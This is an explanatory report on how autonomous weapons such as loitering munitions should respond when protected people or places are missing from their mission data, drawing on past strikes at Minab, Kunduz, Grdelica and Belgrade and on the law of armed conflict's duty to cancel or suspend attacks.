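# How autonomous weapons should respond to protected people and places missing from their mission data

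## The situation and the three possible responses

A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army launches one to look for air-defence vehicles behind an enemy's front line. After forty minutes, its sensors find a vehicle with matching radar emissions, outline and heat, standing in a yard. A building against the yard wall has a red crescent on its roof and people queuing at the door. It is a clinic, and it is missing from the data the army loaded into the munition before launch.

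The munition can break off the attack, pause it until a person decides, or carry it out. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers disagree about which a weapon should do and when, and about how reliably it would recognize the clinic. Protected places have been missing from targeting data before, as in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and engages them (applies force to them) without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses this definition in its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, defines them in nearly the same words in its glossary.

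The definition depends on who picks the target, so it covers some very simple machines. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep sets them off without anyone choosing the target, though the American directive does not cover mines. A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. It can also be autonomous with an operator watching and a working stop button, if it can select and strike a target when the operator does nothing.

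The Department of Defense classes a guided weapon as semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself all the way, provided that an operator has picked either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a group. The same munition is therefore semi-autonomous when sent after three vehicles that a reconnaissance drone filmed that morning, but autonomous when sent after any vehicle of that type inside a box on the map. Missiles that lock on only after launch are a borderline case. The department treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

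Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, drew the same distinction in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles. A commander can apply force to a "where and when", as with an artillery shell, or to a "what". To target a "what", the commander describes a kind of thing and an area, and the weapon's sensors determine exactly where and when it strikes. The clinic is therefore a harder problem for an autonomous weapon than for a guided one, because quite possibly nobody has had a chance to look over the wall. Someone who aims a guided weapon at a particular vehicle in a particular yard has at least had that chance.

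Software that only advises humans also falls outside the definition. It may rank targets or recommend a strike, but a person gives the order. The exact boundary is disputed. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that selects targets and directs drones onto them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. They still require that the software be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so they also exclude purely advisory software. A July 2026 article in Just Security goes further, complaining that the term "has no settled meaning" and that people routinely conflate its sub-types.

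### What the mission data contain

The platform is the vehicle, aircraft or munition that carries out the mission. Its mission data are everything loaded before launch that specifies what to strike, what to spare and where it may operate. In this report, they consist of target profiles, no-strike entries, and limits on area and time.

A target profile is the stored description that a platform compares with what its sensors detect. It might consist of a shape, a radar or infrared signature, a speed and a direction of travel. Article 36 breaks the process into three steps. Sensors produce readings of the surroundings. Software, or a spring in the case of a mine, compares the readings with the profile. If they fall within it and any other stored conditions are met, the weapon applies force at that place and time, without a person evaluating the readings first.

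Mines show how crude a profile can be. A typical anti-personnel mine has the profile "weight greater than 10 kg", and an anti-vehicle mine has something like "greater than 150 kg". Designers intended anti-personnel mines for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat weighing more than 10 kg matches the profile just as well.

More elaborate profiles have the same weakness in a milder form, because a profile is always a stand-in for what the commander wants to hit, and the things that match it only partly overlap with the intended targets. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. The commander may have armoured vehicles in mind, but every running car in the area also matches. The size of the mismatch depends heavily on the target. The ICRC considers a merchant ship unlikely to trigger a profile built on the signature of one type of military submarine,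 while a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily match the trucks of fleeing civilians. Narrowing the profile helps, but the weapon then misses real targets whose readings are slightly off.

A no-strike list is a military register of places that forces may not attack because law or policy protects them. At its simplest, an entry copied to a platform is a position with a boundary around it, and the platform checks the target's position against it. The platform does not need to be able to recognise a hospital to make this check, but the check cannot protect a hospital that nobody has added to the list.

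A weapon could instead store a description of things to avoid, and hold back wherever its sensors detect a match, such as a medical emblem. Article 36 writes the rule as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z" and is wary of it. Like target profiles, such descriptions produce both missed detections and false matches. Article 36's deeper objection is that the law presumes people and things to be civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas a weapon with a list of recognisable exceptions shifts the burden onto civilians to look like one of them.

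Limits of area and time are the box on the map and the clock. Outside them the weapon may not strike at all.

In the yard example, the vehicle matches the target profile, no no-strike entry covers the spot, the yard is inside the permitted area, and the time limit has not passed. Every stored condition for using force is met, so the munition will dive on the vehicle unless its designers have added another check. The mission data would look the same whether someone had examined the neighbouring building and found no reason to protect it or nobody had examined it at all.

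### Who and what is protected

A protected entity is a person or object that the law of armed conflict forbids attacking in the circumstances. The main classes, with an example of each, are:

- civilians: a farmer walking home along a road;
- civilian objects: a family's truck;
- medical units: the clinic by the yard;
- cultural property: a medieval mosque;
- works containing dangerous forces: a dam whose breach would flood the valley below;
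- the wounded: a soldier lying unconscious;
- the surrendering: a soldier who has put down a rifle and raised both hands.

Hospitals, medical transport, cultural property and certain other categories have special protection, which is stronger than the protection of an ordinary house.

The words "in the circumstances" matter because a person or object can gain or lose protection. In an ICRC example, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way. Soldiers can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and the signs are easy to misread. To a sensor, a man laying down his weapon to surrender may look much like one about to aim it. Even the white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among the states that read it as surrender, and the United States and Canada among those that read it as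 an offer to talk.

An unlisted protected entity is a protected person or place that the platform's mission data omit or describe wrongly. Such errors are avoidable for a dam, because its location is fixed, but a soldier who has just surrendered will normally be unlisted no matter how carefully the register is prepared.

The weapon may be about to strike the entity itself, as when an ambulance's outline and engine heat fit the profile of a military truck. Or the entity may be close enough to the real target for the strike to harm it, like the clinic. The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" covers both cases, since it includes force against things the commander never meant to hit as well as unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

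These cases pose different design problems. To spare the ambulance, the system has to treat a match it has already made as possibly wrong. At the clinic the match is correct, since the vehicle really is an air-defence vehicle, and the system has to examine the surroundings instead. Plain profile matching never does that, so a munition with a flawless target profile could still kill everyone in the queue.

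### Abort, pause and continue

An engagement here means an attack on one target, from its selection to the use of force. The three responses are things that can happen to an engagement once a possible protected entity comes into view.

Aborting ends the engagement permanently; the legal term is "cancel". The munition does not return to that vehicle unless a person starts a new attack. Aborting spares the clinic from this strike, but the air-defence vehicle can still shoot at aircraft, and an armed munition is still in the air and has to go somewhere. Unless the platform reports what its sensors detected, the clinic will also be missing from the next munition's data. The weapon may also make a false abort, which is an abort or pause triggered by a sensor fault or by something unprotected, such as a painted shed.

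Pausing means holding the engagement until a human decides; the legal term is "suspend". This requires a working link, a person with enough information to judge, and enough fuel to wait. Meanwhile, the vehicle may drive off, or more patients may arrive. If no answer comes, the weapon has to switch to one of the other two responses, and someone must have chosen which one in advance.

Continuing means carrying out the engagement as planned. It leaves open whether the strike was still permissible, and it is the only one of the three responses that nobody can reverse. A weapon may continue because a check of the building gave no reason to stop, or because the building was never taken into account. The two cases look identical from the yard, but an investigator, or anyone who has to approve the weapon, would want to know which one occurred.

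The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful.

### Four ways to be missing from the data

The clinic might be absent from the munition's data for any of these reasons.

1. Nobody ever recorded it. Doctors set it up in a private house last month and told no army.
2. Someone recorded it, but the record is out of date. The register has the clinic at its old address across town, or still has the present building down as a warehouse.
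3. The register is correct, but the entry never reached the platform. The planners exported the file before the latest update, or cut the data to a smaller area than the one the munition searches.
4. It arrived after launch. The "clinic" is a medical convoy that pulled up beside the vehicle ten minutes ago.

Better surveys, fresher records and a check of the loaded file against the register would deal with much of the first three. Nothing done before launch can put the convoy in the data, so the only safeguards are the platform's own sensors, a live link to someone who knows about it, or limits so tight that such an arrival is improbable. The ICRC holds that users must account in advance for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and points out that such changes become likelier as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes more fluid. Loitering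 munitions are prone to this problem because they are designed to wait. *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (Jurist, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, similarly warned that machines may fail to handle unanticipated situations such as a surrender, a wounded fighter or civilians in the area of operations.

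Whichever of the four things went wrong, the platform in flight has sensor readings of a building and no entry for it. It cannot determine why the entry is missing, so its response cannot depend on the reason.

### Present use

Most autonomous weapons in service today would not operate near the clinic. According to the ICRC, forces typically use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Standard examples are the rapid-firing guns that protect ships and the systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a tank. Mines are the main exception, and their consequences led most states to ban anti-personnel mines.

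The ICRC gives no figures to support "most" and "almost all", and it cites a 2015 working paper for the supervised defensive systems. But it is campaigning for a treaty, so it has no obvious motive to make present practice look more careful than it is.

The same paper describes these limits as loosening. Militaries are building AI into targeting, developing swarms, and widening the types of target and situations of use, with loitering munitions as the leading example. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper from June, states more bluntly that such weapons are "here – and spreading fast". In their joint appeal that August, Guterres and Spoljaric said that the risks had intensified since their first call in 2023 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

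It is harder to tell how far this has gone on the battlefield. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but most of those drones need a continuous link to a human operator, and a single strike typically takes three to six people. They write that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" means more than selecting and striking a target, and they seem to use it to include planning the route and choosing the method of attack.

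An unsupervised munition hunting vehicles beside a clinic departs from nearly all of the usual practices the ICRC describes. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons makes those practices mandatory. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They asked a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

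## How protected places went missing in past strikes

Most of what is known about strikes on protected places missing from the attacker's data comes from cases in which people aimed the weapons. At Minab, Kunduz, Grdelica and Belgrade, a person or a headquarters picked the target for a non-autonomous weapon. These cases are still useful to designers of autonomous weapons because the data went wrong in ways that could recur on any platform, and because in each case someone had a last chance to pause or abort.

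### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons, killing about 156 people, most of them children. The local prosecutor's list of the dead, relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call it a girls' school.

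The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported US investigators' preliminary finding that the military had used outdated data. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had used coordinates supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database had an old entry showing the building as belonging to the base.

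Satellite images show how long the entry had been wrong:

- Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, according to The New York Times.
- By early 2016, the building had separate entrances. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and in 2022 new walls cut off another part of the complex, which is now a medical clinic. These dates come from a Washington Post analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished.
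- On 1 December 2025, people were standing in front of the school, and its walls and grounds appeared to have fresh paint, as described in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).
- At 10.23 on the morning of the strike, the school and the base were both still intact, also according to Amnesty International.

So the military had about ten years to correct the entry, and it didn't need secret sources to do so. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. But the school stood fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation, and an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed it inside the same walled compound. The Associated Press also reported that it was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard and other state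 institutions. Although the pupils were still civilians, these facts help explain how an analyst glancing at one image could mistake the whole block for a base.

#### Who could have noticed

Accounts of the mistake changed over the year. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* traced it to human reviewers working from old information. Reviewers could have found the new walls and the separate entrance only by comparing a current satellite photograph with an older one. Without that comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

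Later reporting weakens that defence. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, summarising reporting by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, says the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

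A note containing the word "school" is more specific than an alert that a record is old, which doesn't show what now stands at the site. Planners who see the same alert on hundreds of records will probably learn to click past it. If the reporting about the note is right, someone in the American system knew what the building was, but the information never reached the entry from which planners took their coordinates. Minab would then be a failure to pass information on as well as to keep it up to date.

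The US military also had fewer people checking for protected places. An unnamed US official told PBS NewsHour, in a broadcast carried by WHYY, that cuts had shrunk the Pentagon office for preventing civilian casualties by 90 percent and the corresponding staff for the Middle East by two thirds.

AI's role in the school strike is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that the Maven Smart System helped to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Maven merges intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. In March, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether it had picked the school. Semafor's sources said that humans were to blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a September Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's own investigators had listed "overreliance"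 on AI among the causes, alongside old imagery and staffing cuts. Both accounts could be true. The false entry was older than the war, and software that turns entries into targets in minutes leaves less time for anyone to question them. Either way, Maven is a planning tool, and a human commander ordered the strike.

#### How long remained

The school could not move, so a pause before launch would have risked little. The planners could have held back this one target until someone had looked at a recent image. Waiting would have given up some of the surprise an attacker has in the opening hours of a war, but the entry had been wrong for a decade, and nothing about the building required striking it that morning.

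After launch, a person could in principle still have diverted the missiles, because recent models of Tomahawk can take new instructions over a satellite link. But staff at the headquarters believed they were attacking a naval base, so they saw no reason to intervene.

There may have been another chance to intervene between the two missiles. Middle East Eye reported that an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called the attack a "double-tap", meaning a second strike on a place just after the first, and that an Iranian UNESCO official also said two separate missiles had hit the school. If several minutes passed between them, an observer with live video might have seen children running out and stopped the second, but nobody could have done so if they arrived seconds apart. Both men speak for a government at war with the United States, and neither gave an interval in the remarks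 quoted.

A check aboard the missile that compared the aim point with a no-strike list would very likely have found nothing wrong, because a building recorded as part of a naval base would not be on such a list. A camera and software trained to recognise schools might have done better, given the play area and painted walls, although pupils inside a classroom can't be seen from above. A more dependable check was available on the ground. According to The Decoder, targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person. This would work because the public map, unlike the no-strike list, does not get its information from the military's database.

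#### The dead, the UN inquiry and the American one

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182.

- The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.
- The UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, of whom 123 were children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
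- Iran's ambassador to the UN gave a figure of at least 175, as cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, which makes 182, according to Egypt Independent.

The lower figures deserve more weight. The prosecutor itemised his count, and the UN mission arrived within one of it.

The UN mission published its findings in September. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. This contradicts the American account less than it seems to, because the missiles went where the planners sent them, and the planners were wrong about what was there. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to a Reuters report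 published by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission described the American forces as reckless and held that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

The United States has still not published its own investigation. An official told CNN that investigators had given their findings to Central Command in April, and blamed the delay on failures going back years. Other sources said that leaders had never ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), reprinted by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).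 In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to hold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. A month after the elections, there was still no report of its release. Until it is published, the accounts of the ignored warnings, the missed note and the influence of AI all rest on unnamed officials, unlike the satellite record of the school.

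### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

At Minab the database was wrong. At Kunduz it was right, but the people who fired did not have it with them.

An American AC-130U gunship began shelling a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz shortly after two in the morning. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, says 42 people were killed. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had sent its coordinates to American and Afghan officials again four days earlier.

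US Central Command's investigation, released with redactions in April 2016, explains why the crew lacked that knowledge. They took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. They expected to receive the missing information during the flight, but a communications system on the aircraft failed.

The crew's intended target was a building that Taliban fighters had occupied, about 400 metres from the hospital. They had its coordinates, but they had moved to a wider orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. Their sensors were less accurate at that distance, and the coordinates led them to an empty field. They looked for a large building that fitted the description they had received by radio, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates lined up with the correct building.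 The crew still relied on the description and kept the hospital as their target, although they had seen no hostile activity there.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, gave the main times when he summarised the investigation in November 2015:

- 2.07: The crew told their headquarters at Bagram air base that they were about to fire, and sent the hospital's coordinates as those of the target. The headquarters had the no-strike list. Nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry.
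- 2.08: The aircraft opened fire.
- 2.20: An officer at Bagram took a call from MSF saying that its hospital was under attack.
- 2.37: The headquarters understood what had happened. By then the aircraft had stopped firing.

MSF's own review put the length of the attack at an hour or more, about twice the American figure.

The message at 2.07 gave the best opportunity to prevent the attack, because the position and the list to check it against were in the same building. The tired staff, in the middle of a battle, had only a minute to compare them, but a computer could have done it almost at once. The aircraft could also have circled for longer before firing, since the hospital was not going to move. By 2.20, twelve minutes into the attack, the only remaining choice was to abort. One officer received a telephone call then, but there was no quick way to pass it on to the people at the guns,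 and the headquarters took another seventeen minutes to understand it.

A simple onboard check would have helped more at Kunduz than in any of the other cases, provided that somebody had loaded the list. A camera searching for a medical emblem might well have failed, because the investigators found no red cross or red crescent on the hospital that the crew could readily see at night. But the coordinates pointed to one building while the crew were aiming at another. Even without a list, a machine could treat that kind of mismatch as a reason to pause, whether or not it knew that the building was a hospital.

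### Grdelica, 12 April 1999

No register could have listed the passenger train that NATO bombs hit in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia during the air campaign against Yugoslavia. At about 11.40 in the morning, a NATO aircraft released a guided bomb (many accounts call it a missile) at a railway bridge in the gorge. The train, which had five carriages, came onto the bridge while the bomb was in the air, and the bomb cut one carriage in half. The aircraft then released a second bomb, which also struck parts of the train. At least ten people died.

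The fullest official assessment is a 2000 report by a committee that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set up to review the NATO campaign. The committee accepted that the bridge was a lawful target and that nobody had aimed at the train, then considered the two bombs separately.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told journalists that the controller guiding the first bomb saw a flash of movement less than a second before impact, too late to divert it. The video NATO showed to support this turned out to be running faster than real time. Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic who analysed it, argued that the controller had considerably longer to react than Clark had suggested. The committee took his objection seriously, but thought that even on his figures the controller probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It concluded that there was not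 enough basis to investigate the first bomb.

The controller had seen the train by the time of the second bomb. He aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the side the train had come from. According to Clark, smoke then covered the bridge, and the first explosion had pushed the train forward into the path of the second bomb. The committee's members disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb was reckless, but agreed that the incident as a whole fell short of their threshold for an investigation.

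For a designer, the two bombs are almost separate cases. With the first, the only possible response was to steer the bomb somewhere harmless within a few seconds, which is too little time for a human to be told about the train, look at it and decide. An onboard sensor that detected something large moving towards the bridge could in principle have triggered a diversion in time, but only if it had a view of the track on either side of the aim point and the bomb had somewhere safe to go. The controller could have kept the second bomb on the aircraft. That would have required no new sensor, only a rule that a sighting of civilians stops all further releases until someone has looked again.

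It is also normal for a train to be on a railway bridge. No one could have put that particular train in the mission data, but a planner could have allowed for trains in general by checking a timetable or scheduling the strike for another hour.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 7 May 1999

Less than a month later, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that his agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. The agency had only a street address for the office, and it used an unsuitable method to locate that address on a map, which led it to the embassy. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues before the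 strike, but it went ahead. China has never accepted that the strike was a mistake. If Tenet's account is right, there were days in which the strike could have been paused, and a no-strike check aboard the aircraft would not have flagged the target.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Drones with AI software reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. This is the only case here that might involve an autonomous weapon.

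AI software on the drones does not prove that they chose whom to attack. Some software only keeps a drone on course towards a target that an operator has already marked, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. Other software helps a drone navigate without satellites. Neither kind makes a drone an autonomous weapon, and even when a drone can select its own targets, an operator may have chosen them in a given attack. Bondar and Mande estimate that most strike drones in Ukraine depend on a continuous link to a person, so an operator is generally the likelier explanation, but an investigator cannot tell from this estimate what happened in a particular attack. To find out, the investigator would want the drone's recovered software and settings, and evidence of whether it was transmitting video to anyone.

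It is also unclear why the civilians were hit. Software may have mistaken them for soldiers or their vehicle for a military one, or they may have been close to something else that matched a target profile. An operator may also have attacked them on purpose, in which case nothing was missing from the data. Until the cause is known, the deaths are not sound evidence of how an autonomous weapon behaves around protected people and places missing from its data.

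### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by how the protected place or people came to be missing from the data.

| How the data went missing | Case | Autonomous weapon? | Response still possible | Would an onboard check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever recorded it | None of these cases | | | |
| The record was out of date | Minab | No | Pause or abort before launch; perhaps abort before the second missile | No-strike check: very likely not. Recognising a school by camera: perhaps |
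| The record was out of date | Belgrade embassy | No | Pause or abort for days before the strike | No-strike check: no, since the databases had the old address |
| The record was right but never reached the platform | Kunduz | No | Pause at 2.07; abort from 2.20 | No-strike check: yes, with the list loaded. Searching for an emblem: probably not |
| It arrived after launch | Grdelica, first bomb | No | Divert the bomb within seconds | No-strike check: no. Detecting movement near the bridge: perhaps |
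| Nothing was missing by then, as the controller had seen the train | Grdelica, second bomb | No | Abort before release | Yes, a rule against further releases after a sighting |
| Not established | Zaporizhzhia | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The empty first row is probably misleading, because an attack on a makeshift clinic that no army has heard of is less likely to prompt an official inquiry than an attack on a famous hospital or an embassy. Attacks that someone called off in time also rarely lead to investigations, which skews the sample further. These cases can therefore show how strikes go wrong, but not how often they do or how many strikes a given check would stop unnecessarily.

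Before the strikes at Minab, Kunduz and Belgrade, there were signs of trouble. At Minab there were reportedly alerts about old data, at Kunduz the coordinates did not match the chosen building, and at Belgrade an officer had doubts. In each case the attack could proceed without anyone resolving the problem. Adding more warnings to such a system would probably achieve little. A warning could instead hold the attack until somebody answers it, but this would be much more disruptive, because every false alarm would then cause a delay and perhaps lose the target.

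The cases differ most in how much a no-strike check would have helped. At Kunduz, it would have been close to decisive. At Minab and Belgrade, it would have been worse than useless if anyone had relied on it, because it would have found no conflict and given false assurance. Copying a register onto a weapon also copies the register's mistakes. To catch them, the weapon or its mission planners need information from another source, such as a public map, a recent photograph or the platform's own sensors.

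The crew over Kunduz could have noticed that the coordinates did not match the building, and any later crew could notice such a mismatch even if nobody had planned for it. An autonomous weapon will compare the two every time, but only if its designers included that check.

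## What the law requires when a protected entity comes into view

The clinic by the yard has the same legal protection whether or not it appears on a no-strike list, because the list only records protection that already exists. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take to respect that protection. Most concern planning, but one clause, 57(2)(b), covers what an attacker must do on discovering a problem during an attack.

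### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not.

Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them obligatory, also binds states outside the treaty. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and custom, and the customary versions apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the precautions in attack as Rules 15 to 21, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack (Rule 19).

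The US government has criticised that study's methods, and states can disagree about the exact content of a customary rule, but the core of the rule is fairly secure. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, sees no legal bar to autonomous weapons as such, but still treats Article 57(2) as customary law that binds every state. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the treaty, so customary law governed the strike on the school at Minab.

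### Care, verification and proportionality

The first duty in Article 57 is to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, notes that "military operations" is broader than "attacks" because it includes movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. The duty therefore already applies during the forty minutes when the munition is searching for the vehicle. It covers, for instance, where the munition circles and where it would come down if its engine failed.

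Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The drafters considered a duty to "ensure" that targets are military but rejected it as unrealistic, so an attacker who checked properly and was still wrong has not broken this rule.

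Proper checking is still demanding. Quéguiner reads the rule as requiring attackers to check targets systematically, using the most effective means reasonably available to them. They must also look into the target's immediate surroundings, because otherwise they cannot estimate the harm to civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows that the duty to check lasts until the attack is carried out, and cites the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, under which putting a target on an approved list does not discharge it. On this view, the planners at Minab had to make a current check of the school even though they had a database entry.

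Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must then apply the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The ICRC also counts reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients going without treatment because the strike cut a clinic's electricity.

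The military advantage of a strike can change while the munition is in the air. The ICRC accepts that an army sending loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger air attack may count each strike's contribution to that attack. Destroying the air-defence vehicle could bring a large advantage while bombers are on their way and a much smaller one once their commander has recalled them, but the munition's sensors detect neither the bombers' approach nor their recall.

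### The duty to cancel or suspend, phrase by phrase

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

Lawyers disagree about when "an attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that each selection and engagement of a target is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. It points to the treaty on landmines, which applies several rules about attacks from when someone lays the mine. Other writers place the start at the selection of a target or at the use of force. The disagreement has limited effect on the clinic's protection. If the munition detects the clinic before selecting the vehicle, there is no attack to cancel yet under the later-start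 views, but the rules on verification and proportionality still forbid starting an unlawful one.

"Shall be cancelled or suspended" allows the weapon either to abort the attack or to pause it, provided it does not strike while the reason for stopping remains. Suspension suits a situation that may change, such as a queue of people who will go home at closing time. It makes less sense for an ambulance, except to confirm that the vehicle is one.

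The phrase is passive, so it does not identify who must cancel the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack (reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*). Rule 19 is similarly softer than the treaty clause, requiring each party to the conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend. Neither the declaration nor Rule 19 requires anyone to stop a shell that has already been fired.

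"Becomes apparent" suggests more than a suspicion, so a blurred red shape on a roof probably would not meet that test. But the duty to verify still applies, and an unclear sign of a hospital is a reason to look again if feasible. At Grdelica, by contrast, the controller had seen the train before he released the second bomb.

### When only a machine is looking

If the munition's camera records the red crescent and the queue, but nobody sees the pictures because jamming has cut the link, it is unclear whether anything has "become apparent" in the legal sense.

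One answer is that the target's protected status must become apparent to a person. The British declaration best supports this reading, since officers hold the authority to cancel an attack. But an army could then escape the duty to cancel by using weapons with no communications link, which can hardly be the purpose of a rule meant to protect civilians.

Jensen, by contrast, holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the information prompting it comes from outside or from the weapon itself. A detection by the onboard software would then be enough. The wording of Rule 19 gives this some support, because it places the duty on the party to the conflict and not on a particular officer, and one could reasonably attribute a weapon's detections to the army using it. No international court appears to have ruled on the point.

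The case is harder when a munition cannot detect protected people or places. If it has only a radar receiver, it gets no evidence of the clinic, so on any reading of the law nothing becomes apparent. Any breach must have happened earlier, when someone chose that weapon for that place. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot use an autonomous weapon's limits as an excuse for skipping precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If a remotely piloted drone was available and would have let someone see the queue and hold fire, the attacker may have had to use the drone. The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate, and so unlawful from the start, if the attacker activates a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it.

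Jensen reaches a similar conclusion by considering weapon design. He treats the capacity to cancel an attack as a legal requirement that states must check when they review a new weapon.

Jensen writes that the duty to cancel lasts until the attack is launched. By "launched" he must mean something closer to the munition's final dive than its take-off, because otherwise his requirement that the weapon be able to cancel would have no purpose. One objection to this requirement is that armies have always used weapons they could not call back, and Jensen himself quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first rock thrown in anger. But a shell lands within a minute or two at a place someone has picked, whereas a loitering munition may circle for hours before it dives.

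A poorer army has a fair complaint here, because, as Quéguiner points out, the law does not oblige anyone to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. But the army still may not use a munition with a crude sensor over a town, even though the same munition might be lawful against warships in empty sea.

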